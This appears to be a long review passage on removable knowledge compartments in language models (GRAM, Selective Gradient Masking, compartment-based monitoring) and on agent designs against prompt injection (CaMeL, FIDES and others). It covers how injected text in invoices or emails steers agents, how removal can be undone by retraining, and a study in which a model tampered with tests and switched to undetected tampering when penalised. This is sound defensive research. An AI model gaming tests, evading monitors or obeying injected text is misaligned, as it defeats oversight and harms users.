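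Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one internal channel of a language model. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that channel also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once a compartment holds something useful about a subject, it also improves predictions on related text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

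Absorption matters because labels are never complete. Suppose a developer finds 80 of 100 virology papers and deletes them from the training text. The model then learns virology from the other 20. If the developer instead uses gradient routing to send the 80 to a removable compartment, much of what the model learns from the other 20 should end up there too. In a small model trained on children's stories, routing removed a topic better than deletion when some labels were missing. But the model also got worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

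A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, showed how imprecise the early method was. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to the compartment. Deleting it then damaged predictions on ordinary web text slightly more than on biology text. A short round of further training repaired most of the general damage, but predictions on biology text stayed measurably worse.

### Selective Gradient Masking

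Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called Selective Gradient Masking. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia:

1. In every layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.
2. Sort the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology makes up 3.7 percent of the text. Mark a random tenth of the remaining articles as non-biology and leave the others unlabelled.
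3. On a biology article, calculate corrections for the whole network, then discard all of them except those for the reserved weights.
4. On an article marked as non-biology, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
5. On an unlabelled article, train the whole network normally.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The main improvement is in step 3. The earlier method blocked corrections partway through the calculation, which also distorted the corrections to weights that were supposed to learn. On the Wikipedia task, a model fully trained with the earlier method performed about as well as a model trained on filtered text had after a fifth of its training.

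Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of filtering. One removes biology articles from the training text, and the other also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows what share of a standard model's training each method effectively lost.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
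| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Elsewhere they give the slowdown in general learning as 6 percent. Both figures compare the method with a model trained on everything. The filtered models did better than that baseline on general knowledge because they spent the same training budget on fewer subjects. The masked model lost about 14 percent compared with a model that never saw the biology articles. The 38 percent loss in related fields is a bigger problem, since a hospital would want a model that knows medicine even if it can't discuss virus design.

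The removal was harder to undo than that of a standard unlearning method, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals on the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as the standard model. This took 92 million tokens for both the masked model and the more strictly filtered one, but only 13 million for the unlearned model. An attacker would need seven times as much text to undo the masking as to undo the unlearning, though 92 million tokens is only several hundred books.

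Even with the compartment on, the model was poor at biology, as if it had lost 85 percent of the standard model's training. A vetted laboratory would therefore gain little from switching the compartment on. A looser version, which let biology text change some shared weights, reduced that loss to 30 percent, but deleting its compartment removed less of the biology (88 percent instead of 99).

### GRAM

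Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted several compartments in one model, each good enough to be worth switching on. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. Each layer has a large core, which is always on, and a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the neurons in a layer calculate

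output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ · virology(*x*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*x*) + *m*₃ · nuclear(*x*) + *m*₄ · code(*x*)

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, and the core learns from it only some of the time.

Three settings control the training:

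- The auxiliary factor sets how often restricted text appears. At 3, the model sees virology three times as often as its share of the data would imply, and sees slightly less general text.
- The auxiliary spread is the chance that the core also learns from a batch of restricted text.
- The core robustness is the chance that a random module is on while the model trains on general text, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

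A higher auxiliary spread improves performance but weakens separation. In tests on children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the model's score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 matches a standard model. The score on topics the model was supposed to lose also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Core robustness works best at middle values. At 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. At 1, the core depended on the modules and scored 0.79 without them.

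### The compute ratio

These scores are compute ratios. The raw measure of a language model's performance is its loss, which is higher the worse it predicts the next token. Loss is hard to interpret because a small improvement late in training can take as much computation as a large one early on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into training time:

compute ratio = *s*(loss of the tested model) ÷ *s*(final loss of the standard model)

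Here *s*(ℓ) is the number of steps the standard model needs to reach loss ℓ. They record the standard model's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve

*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

which they can solve for the number of steps:

*s*(ℓ) = (*A* ÷ ℓ)^(1/α) − *s*₀

For a made-up example, let *A* be 8, *s*₀ be 0 and α be 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the standard model's loss is about 3.185 and a modular model's is 3.30, which is 3.6 percent higher. The standard model reached a loss of 3.30 after (8 ÷ 3.30)¹⁰ ≈ 7,010 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.70, which is equivalent to wasting 30 percent of the modular model's training.

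A model never trained on a subject still scores above 0 on it, because knowledge of general English and science is enough to predict much of a virology paper, for example. A ratio of 0.6 or 0.7 on a removed subject can therefore mean complete removal, and the right comparison is a model trained without that subject. The ratio also measures only prediction, not the ability to plan an experiment.

### From children's stories to virology

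Roland and colleagues first trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one on the core topics alone and four on the core plus one extra topic each.

| Method | Core topics | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
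|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Five filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix (separate experts, no shared core) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The gap between 0.94 and 0.96 is within the uncertainty across repeated training runs. The stories, however, clearly differ. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring before dawn, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

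The next test used a model with 800 million weights and more realistic data. The core text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised or private code. Each had about 40 million tokens. GRAM's performance was close to the standard model's on general text and to the filtered models' on both kept and removed subjects. It also resisted retraining about as well as the filtered models did, though the retraining attack used only half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than Shilov and colleagues used.

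Switching on all four modules at once worked too, even though the model had never trained that way. A developer could therefore choose among 16 combinations.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison. It trains a model on core text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each restricted subject. GRAM did better in two other tests. The add-ons interfered with one another when several were on together, and they removed subjects less thoroughly when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM but 0.85 with add-ons or filtering. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. A developer with excellent labels who needs only one subject at a time has little reason to prefer GRAM to add-ons.

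### What the fivefold saving covers

Filtering needs a separate training run for each version of a model. Five versions (the core alone, and the core plus each of four subjects) take five runs, while GRAM produces all of them in one. If a run costs $10 million, the five versions cost $50 million with filtering and $10 million with GRAM. All 16 combinations of the subjects would cost $160 million with filtering. A developer who wants only one restricted version saves nothing by using GRAM and might as well filter.

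GRAM's four modules also add about 197 million weights to the 800-million-weight model, so it takes up roughly a quarter more memory. Each active module increases the computation in a layer's neurons by 10 percent. Roland and colleagues shortened the training to compensate, so their comparisons already account for the extra training computation. GRAM still needs far less computation than weight-sparse training, which takes at least a hundred times the usual amount. But a compartment only shows where the model keeps a subject, not how it does a task, which a sparse circuit can show.

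The results held across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. General performance stayed close to the standard model's, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which the core text supplies anyway, while large ones learn more of the subject itself. They also note in their announcement that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean the restricted model becomes less dangerous with size.

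The 5-billion-weight run shows that the method works at that scale, but it measures the performance cost poorly. The model did better on the virology it was supposed to keep than the trend predicted. In most of the smaller runs, corrections from general text had diluted those meant for the modules, so the researchers compensated by showing restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion weights, they fixed the dilution but still showed restricted text at the higher rate. They also trained only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes.

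No public product uses GRAM yet. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company hasn't applied the method to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which developed GRAM, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called it a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download and alter such models, so removing knowledge before release gives more protection than training the model to refuse.

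### How this differs from a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small trained router sends each token to only a few of the sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves that an expert gets no correction from tokens that don't pass through it. This resembles gradient routing, and an abstract for *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes the method as a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts".

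In GRAM, people choose the labels that determine which module learns. An ordinary router instead learns to divide work among its experts in whatever way improves prediction. Those experts don't reliably correspond to subjects, so deleting one might remove parts of what the model learned about both punctuation and chemistry.

The DEMix row in the stories table shows that labels alone aren't enough to keep performance high. DEMix gives each labelled subject its own expert but has no large shared core, so every expert has to learn basic English from its own share of the text. Each topic expert had only a few percent of the stories, so none learned to write well. GRAM's shared core keeps its performance high, but restricted knowledge can leak into it.

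### Reading the compartments as a monitor

A compartment could also reveal what a model is doing. If a model can't do virology without its virology module, activity in that module is a sign that it is doing virology. Cloud and colleagues briefly suggested this in 2024. In November 2026, Watts and Sokol developed the idea into a full design, which nobody has tested, in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*. They did so because they expect a model's visible reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

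GRAM's operator decides which modules are on, whereas in Watts and Sokol's design the model selects them for each token. General layers called the commander process the input and plan. A router then sends the work to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and cyberattacks, and a last set of shared layers turns the result into output. The commander also has labelled experts for skills such as deception, long-term planning and evading detection. A monitor records which parts the model uses.

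The main warning sign is certain modules activating together. A student's question about how influenza spreads would activate only the virology module. That module should activate alongside those for deception and detection evasion less often, and the system could respond by switching off a module, restricting the model's tools or alerting staff. Some honest work would still cause false alarms. For example, a security firm hired to break into a bank's network needs both cyberattack skills and ways to avoid detection.

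Watts and Sokol add that developers should never penalise a model in training for triggering the monitor, because the penalty could teach the model to do the same work with unlabelled parts.

They predict that performance will drop by around 6 percent, based on the Wikipedia experiment. Running costs might even go down, because each token uses only some of the modules and the monitor doesn't need a second language model to read the first one's reasoning. The 6 percent looks optimistic because it comes from separating one subject in a small model, and performance in related fields dropped by 38 percent in that experiment. Planning and understanding other people's intentions are related to nearly everything a model does, and even the invoice agent needs some grasp of deception to recognise a forgery, so separating these abilities would probably reduce performance by more than 6 percent.

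They propose five experiments:

| Question | Test | Result that would support the design |
|---|---|---|
| Does module activity reveal a skill when there is no written reasoning? | Train a small modular model on artificial tasks | The monitor catches clearly more than one that sees only outputs, with tolerable false alarms |
| Is the skill really in its module? | Delete the module | That skill gets worse and others survive |
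| What does the design cost? | Compare with a standard mixture of experts at similar expense | A small gap, ideally under 10 percent |
| Does the separation survive pressure? | Penalise the model for using the labelled module | The skill gets worse instead of moving elsewhere |
| Can developers convert an existing model? | Add a trained expert to a small open model and repeat the other tests | The same results hold |

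Watts and Sokol expect at least some versions to succeed clearly on the first two questions, with a moderate loss of performance at first and weaker results for converted models. They would consider dropping the idea if even the strictest version gave no useful signal and deleting its modules left the skills intact. They are less willing to give up over lost performance, since they expect AI companies to reduce the loss later, which makes their prediction about performance the hardest to refute.

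### Leakage into shared weights

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage with a bilingual model of 64 million weights that kept Spanish in a compartment. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the compartment, the model performed as well in Spanish as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

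Even a low leakage rate can matter with enough data. If a very large training set contained 10 billion unlabelled tokens of virology and 0.7 percent leaked, the shared weights would learn as much as from 70 million tokens, which is more than the 40 million in the dataset used to train GRAM's virology module. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English. The missing labels in this test were random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in everyday words.

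Absorption should limit leakage, but the evidence for absorption is mixed. In the bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in small reinforcement-learning tasks and didn't find a strong separation.

A monitor can miss leaked knowledge because the model can use it without activating the module. Watts and Sokol reply that a model will usually rely on the module anyway because it gives better results. That is plausible for a model that isn't hiding anything, but their fourth experiment would be a better guide to how a model behaves when it is hiding something.

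### Dangerous skills built from harmless ones

A model without a chemical-weapons module might still work out the missing knowledge by combining general chemistry with good planning. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with useful ones, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Watts and Sokol argue that monitoring is less vulnerable to this problem than removal, since it would be easier for a model to use its virology module than to rebuild virology from other subjects without activating that module. Their argument is more convincing for virology, which has its own facts and vocabulary, than for cyberattacks, which consist largely of ordinary programming.

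A reader of Roland and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether removal would still be useful once models can learn continually or work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that an attacker would have to supply huge amounts of virology text, which requires computation and which the developer of a closed model could notice. This reply is weakest for open-weight models, where removal is most attractive, because nobody would be monitoring a downloaded copy.

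### Later training and larger models

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation. Watts and Sokol would keep routing and testing for leakage throughout later training, which would require labelling the later tasks as well.

The best evidence that routing can work at this stage comes from Ward and colleagues. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the test. Their monitor detected only one kind of tampering. When they penalised what it detected, the model switched to another kind in about 26 percent of attempts. When they instead routed the detected cases to a compartment and then deleted the compartment, tampering almost disappeared, and the share of puzzles the model solved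 was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

Ward and colleagues added new compartments to a finished model, so their result doesn't show that compartments from earlier training would survive. They report that routing often led to worse task performance than penalties did. One possible reason is that the model learns part of the useful skill in the compartment, and deleting the compartment removes that part. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, but they trained it on fixed examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and only once per method.

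The largest test of compartments built in from the start is still GRAM's 5-billion-weight model. Roland and colleagues expect that using the method in production would take significant engineering work, which their compute ratios don't include.

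## Experiments on agents that separate planning from untrusted data

Another group of designs defends against prompt injection by controlling what a model reads, whereas gradient routing controls what it knows. These designs are useful because no training method yet makes a language model reliably ignore instructions hidden in its data. They use one model that can act but never sees text from outsiders, and another that reads this text but can't act. Researchers have tested them on complete tasks, with far more capable models than the readable and compartmented networks, so the results better indicate how much performance a buyer would lose.

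### A planner that never sees the invoice

The programmer Simon Willison described the basic version, the dual-model pattern, in April 2023. One model takes the user's request, makes the plan and uses the tools. A second model reads untrusted text, meaning anything an outsider could have written, and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes material between them. In the invoice agent, this would work as follows:

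1. A clerk asks the agent to pay the latest bill from a paper supplier, and the planner asks for the invoice.
2. The orchestrator stores the invoice and gives the planner only a name for it, such as INVOICE_1.
3. The planner asks the reader to find the amount and the account number in INVOICE_1.
4. The orchestrator stores the reader's answers and gives the planner two more names, AMOUNT_1 and ACCOUNT_1.
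5. The planner orders a payment of AMOUNT_1 to ACCOUNT_1. The orchestrator fills in the real values and calls the bank.

Programmers call this passing results by reference. It is stricter than the design of the four-part invoice agent, whose planner sees the four extracted fields. A field for the supplier's name can hold a sentence addressed to the planner, but a planner that gets results by reference would never read it.

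But the planner can't detect that AMOUNT_1 is ten times last month's bill. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them, so the firm still needs the four-part agent's reviewer to catch a false account number.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) lists six patterns, including the dual-model pattern. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

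| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned email or payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
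| Dual model | A planner with tools handles the reader's results by reference | Falsify the values the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Falsify values, within the program's steps |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

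The catalogue's example of map-reduce is an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice, and its author could have achieved the same result by sending a real one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents that can do less. The experiments test how much less these agents can do.

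### CaMeL and the plan as a program

The best-known system of the "code, then execute" type is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, presented with colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads the data. A simplified plan for the invoice agent might be:

```
for order in open_orders():
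    invoice = find_invoice(order.number)
    total = reader("What is the total due?", invoice)
    if total == order.amount:
        pay(register_account(order.supplier), order.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may see it, and checks the tags against rules before each action. Suppose one rule requires the account number in any payment to come from the firm's own records. This program passes because it takes the account number from the supplier register and the amount from the purchase order. If the program had taken the account number from the reader, the interpreter would have blocked the payment, even if the number was correct.

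In this program, the invoice affects only whether a payment happens. A forger could trigger a payment that the firm has already ordered, but the money would go to the registered supplier.

This protection is stronger than a filter that scans incoming text because it doesn't depend on any model recognising an attack. But someone has to write good rules, and the planner has to write a working program for data it has never seen.

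### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. Every piece of data carries a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and a label listing who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

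If finance and legal may read a contract, and finance and purchasing may read an invoice, then only finance may read a summary of both. Rules based on these labels let the agent take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision, and send information only to people who may read all of its sources.

These rules would block most useful work in an ordinary agent, because after reading one untrusted email, the agent would count as untrusted for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides only the untrusted parts of each result from the planner. For example, the planner receives the date and amount of a bank transfer, but it gets a reference in place of the description, which a stranger may have written.

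The planner can also request an answer from the reader in a restricted form, such as a yes or no or a choice among eight options, and then process it. Such an answer carries too little information to contain an instruction. A firm can let these answers influence actions, though hostile text could still change a no to a yes.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. The table shows benign utility in percent.

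| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES has a completion rate 8 points higher than an ordinary agent under the same rules. That is the right comparison for a bank that has already decided to enforce the rules. But FIDES's completion rate is 34 points lower than that of an unrestricted agent. Hiding the text accounts for about 24 of those points, and the rules account for the rest.

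The loss from hiding text is probably due more to GPT-4o than to the design. The model could use references and question the reader correctly, but not consistently, and it sometimes confused one reference with another. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES without rules came within 6.3 points of an ordinary agent using the same model. With rules, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew to 16 points.

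Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without the rules and none against FIDES with them. This protection isn't worth the added difficulty on the travel tasks, where the rules let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as nothing confidential leaks. The ordinary agent therefore lost nothing by obeying the rules, while FIDES still had to work with hidden text.

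### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks a blind planner can do. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*

For the invoice agent, the distinction looks like this:

| Request | What the planner needs to learn |
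|---|---|
| Forward today's invoices to the accountant | Nothing, since it can pass them by reference |
| Send the accountant a summary of today's invoices | Nothing, since the reader can write the summary and the planner can pass it on |
| If an invoice is overdue, tell the manager | One yes-or-no answer, or a program with a branch |
| Do what the supplier's letter asks | The letter itself |

The first two are data-independent. The third depends on the data, but a restricted answer is enough. The fourth gives an outsider control over the agent by design, and no arrangement of models can make it safe without a way to tell whether the letter is genuine.

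In AgentDojo, the right steps depend on the data in 5 percent of office tasks and 10 percent of travel tasks, but in about 43 percent of Slack tasks and 44 percent of banking tasks. Compared with the unrestricted agent, FIDES with rules lost 16 points on office tasks and about 46 points each on Slack and banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent is asked to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting transfer, and AgentDojo counts this as a failure, so part of the measured performance loss comes from tasks that FIDES's developers think the agent should not complete.

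Other tasks fail even though nobody would object to them. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) describe a user who asks for a reply to an email with a named file attached. The agent may have to search a cloud drive and open several candidates, and a plan written beforehand may leave out one of those steps. In another case, a website emails the user a one-time code and says where to enter it. The user wants the agent to log in, so it has to follow an outsider's instruction.

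Li and colleagues also measured how a fixed plan affects performance. Their system normally lets a separate model approve steps that the first plan missed. Under attack, an agent built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B completed 44.3 percent of tasks with this option and 35.8 percent without it, compared with 40.1 percent for the unprotected agent. Attacks succeeded 5.1 percent of the time with the option and 4.8 percent without it, so in this test fixing the plan reduced performance and barely improved safety.

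### What later tests of CaMeL found

Three teams have run CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own defences: Li and colleagues; Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*; and He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*. The table gives benign utility, and running cost as a multiple of the unprotected agent's.

| Tested by | Model | Unprotected | CaMeL | Running cost of CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
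| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 7.4 times the tokens |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | 14.4 times the latency, 11.7 times the tokens |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 7.4 times the latency, 4.0 times the tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 12.95 times the latency |

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL in any of these tests. CaMeL's benign utility fell by 20 to 23 points with three of the models and by 34 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. This larger drop fits the results for FIDES, where a better model recovered much of the lost utility. Writing a whole program without seeing the data is harder than choosing the next step after seeing the last result, and weak models have the most difficulty with it.

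The reported overheads differ partly because the teams measured different things. Li et al. timed 200 AgentDojo runs, in which the unprotected agent took 6.3 seconds and CaMeL took 81.7. They attribute the delay to repeated calls to the model for writing and running code. He et al. measured latency and tokens while the agents were under attack. An unprotected agent that obeys an attacker does extra work, which raises the baseline and makes every defence's overhead look smaller than it would without an attack. CaMeL's output in that test also varied by model, from about 3,200 tokens per task with Llama to about 23,000 with Gemini.

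Under attack, CaMeL and an unprotected agent can complete about the same share of tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL completed 42.5 percent of the user's tasks across four kinds of attack. The unprotected agent completed 42.7 percent, but it also carried out the attacker's goal in 17 percent of cases. CaMeL therefore lowers task completion mostly when there is no attack, which is nearly all the time for an agent that is rarely attacked.

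### CaMeL on a computer screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This should be hard for a planner that cannot see the screen, because while a "send email" tool always sends an email, a click can log in, delete a file or close a window, depending on what is under the pointer.

The planner therefore has to predict what might be on the screen. Its plans follow a routine of looking, testing a prediction and then acting. For example, a plan might call a reader to describe the screen, check whether a cookie notice is in the way, and close it if so. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. Of 60 tasks, the system completed 35 within three attempts with the routine and 11 without it.

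Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, had solved 109 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks. The CaMeL version solved 62 of those (57 percent) at least once in five attempts, and 31 (28 percent) on the first attempt. A user would need a way to tell which of the five attempts had worked, and couldn't use repeated attempts for something that can only be done once, such as sending a message.

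The baseline was also weak. Foerster and colleagues limited Claude to 15 steps per task to save time and money, and it scored 37.7 percent, while the published score at 50 steps is 58.1 percent. The loss would be larger if measured against the best unrestricted agent.

They report a 19 percent improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. Of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can grade automatically, the CaMeL version solved 77 within three attempts, and UI-TARS alone solved 60. However, the CaMeL version solved only 51 on the first attempt, and it had the advantage of plans written by a much larger model. The planner mattered far more than the model that read the screen. When Foerster and colleagues put three very different screen-reading models under the same kind of planner, all three solved between 65 and 68 percent of the same 60 tasks in five attempts.

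The CaMeL version used 1.88 times the tokens of the unprotected agent, a far smaller increase than in the AgentDojo tests. One likely reason is that an ordinary screen agent already uses many tokens, because it calls its model on a new screenshot at every step, whereas CaMeL calls the planner once. A FIDES version of the same agent completed a similar number of tasks but used 29.6 times the tokens, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. The 1.88 figure was also measured without the rules that check where values came from, which Foerster and colleagues dropped because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to.

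Without those rules, a hostile page can still mislead the reader and make the plan follow a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues added a second model to verify the reader's reports, which raised token use to 6.57 times the baseline but did not stop their own attacks.

### Cheaper designs

Several designs from 2026 let the agent read untrusted text but check the actions it then tries to take. In ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, a model that sees only the user's request and a trusted list of tools first writes a set of permissions. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission covers one payment of exactly $100 to that recipient. Ordinary software compares every proposed action with the permissions, which takes almost no time. A second model reviews the request only when the agent needs a step that no permission covers.

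Most of the protection comes from checking the values. When Li and colleagues removed that check in a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of successful attacks rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Having a model review every action instead of using the permissions increased the running time from 1.8 to 3.6 times that of the unprotected agent and let slightly more attacks through.

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests whether outside text caused an agent's action. Before each action, it reruns the step with that text rewritten as neutral statements. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the agent no longer proposes the action, AttriGuard blocks it.

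AGENTSYS, by Wen and colleagues, protects the agent's working memory. The main agent specifies in advance which fields it wants, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker reads the full result, fills in the fields and is then discarded. The main agent sees the contents of the fields, so this design is close to the four-part invoice agent and less strict than passing by reference.

AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks programming agents at the level of the operating system. Programs must ask the operating system before they open a file, delete it or contact another computer, and AgentBouncer intercepts these requests. Fixed rules and stored decisions handle the routine ones, and a language model judges whether each of the others is safe and necessary for the task. This covers tools that do their advertised job but secretly do something else as well, a case that planning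 in isolation doesn't address.

| Design | Model and test | Unprotected | Protected | Added running cost | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 66.3% | 64.3% | 1.63 times the latency | 0% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 54.4% | 2.9 times the latency | 0% |
| AGENTSYS | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 63.5% | 64.4% | 4.0 times the tokens | 0.8% |
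| AgentBouncer | GPT-5.6 Luna, 85 programming tasks | 71.5% | 72.9% | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task | 10.6% |

On these figures, checking actions lowers benign utility by at most about 5 points, compared with 20 or more for CaMeL. AgentBouncer's 47 seconds would be too long for a chat but would hardly matter for a programming task running in the background. AgentBouncer raised at least one false alarm in 3.4 percent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 percent of harmless calls failed, because most programs keep running when the operating system refuses a minor request.

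Designs that sacrifice less performance give up the security guarantee. In ToolFence, a model can grant new permissions, so attackers can try to make a harmful step look necessary. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence still let through 29.4 percent of the attacks in AgentLAB, which are spread over many steps. Li and colleagues found that 35.2 percent of AgentLAB attacks succeeded against CaMeL, so isolating the planner isn't a complete defence either.

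### When protection seems to improve performance

Some protected agents complete more ordinary tasks than unprotected ones. Hiding information can't help a perfect decision-maker, but it may help language models because they lose track of long texts. In Wen and colleagues' test, the long tasks AGENTSYS completed made up 24.6 percent of all tasks, against 19.1 percent for the unprotected agent. For short tasks, the figures were 39.8 and 44.5 percent. An uncluttered memory could plausibly explain the gain on long tasks, but the overall gain is 0.8 points, or less than one of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Isolation without the two other checks in AGENTSYS lowered benign utility to 56.1 percent.

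IPIGuard, a less strict design similar to CaMeL, plans its tool calls first but allows extra steps that only read data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised benign utility from 57.6 to 73.9 percent. He et al. found that this was because Gemini often stopped to ask the user what time it was, and planning in advance prevented that. Llama 3.3 70B gained nothing from the planning, and with IPIGuard it scored about 2 points below the unprotected agent. Llama often made small formatting errors in its tool calls. Training it to resist attacks raised its score from 59.8 to 78.3 percent, largely because the training fixed these errors.

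A developer could correct both faults without adding any protection, so the proper baseline is an unprotected agent with the same fixes. These gains would probably shrink or turn into losses against that baseline.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Every AgentDojo figure for CaMeL given here comes from a team promoting a competing design. These figures may understate CaMeL's performance even without bad faith, because a team spends months tuning its own system and perhaps days setting up a rival's. Li and colleagues gave CaMeL the same model for planning and reading, and He and colleagues say they used the settings that each defence's developers recommended. But CaMeL depends heavily on how well its planner writes programs. Foerster and colleagues found that better instructions to the planner more than tripled the number of tasks solved, and a rival team has little reason to look for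 such instructions.

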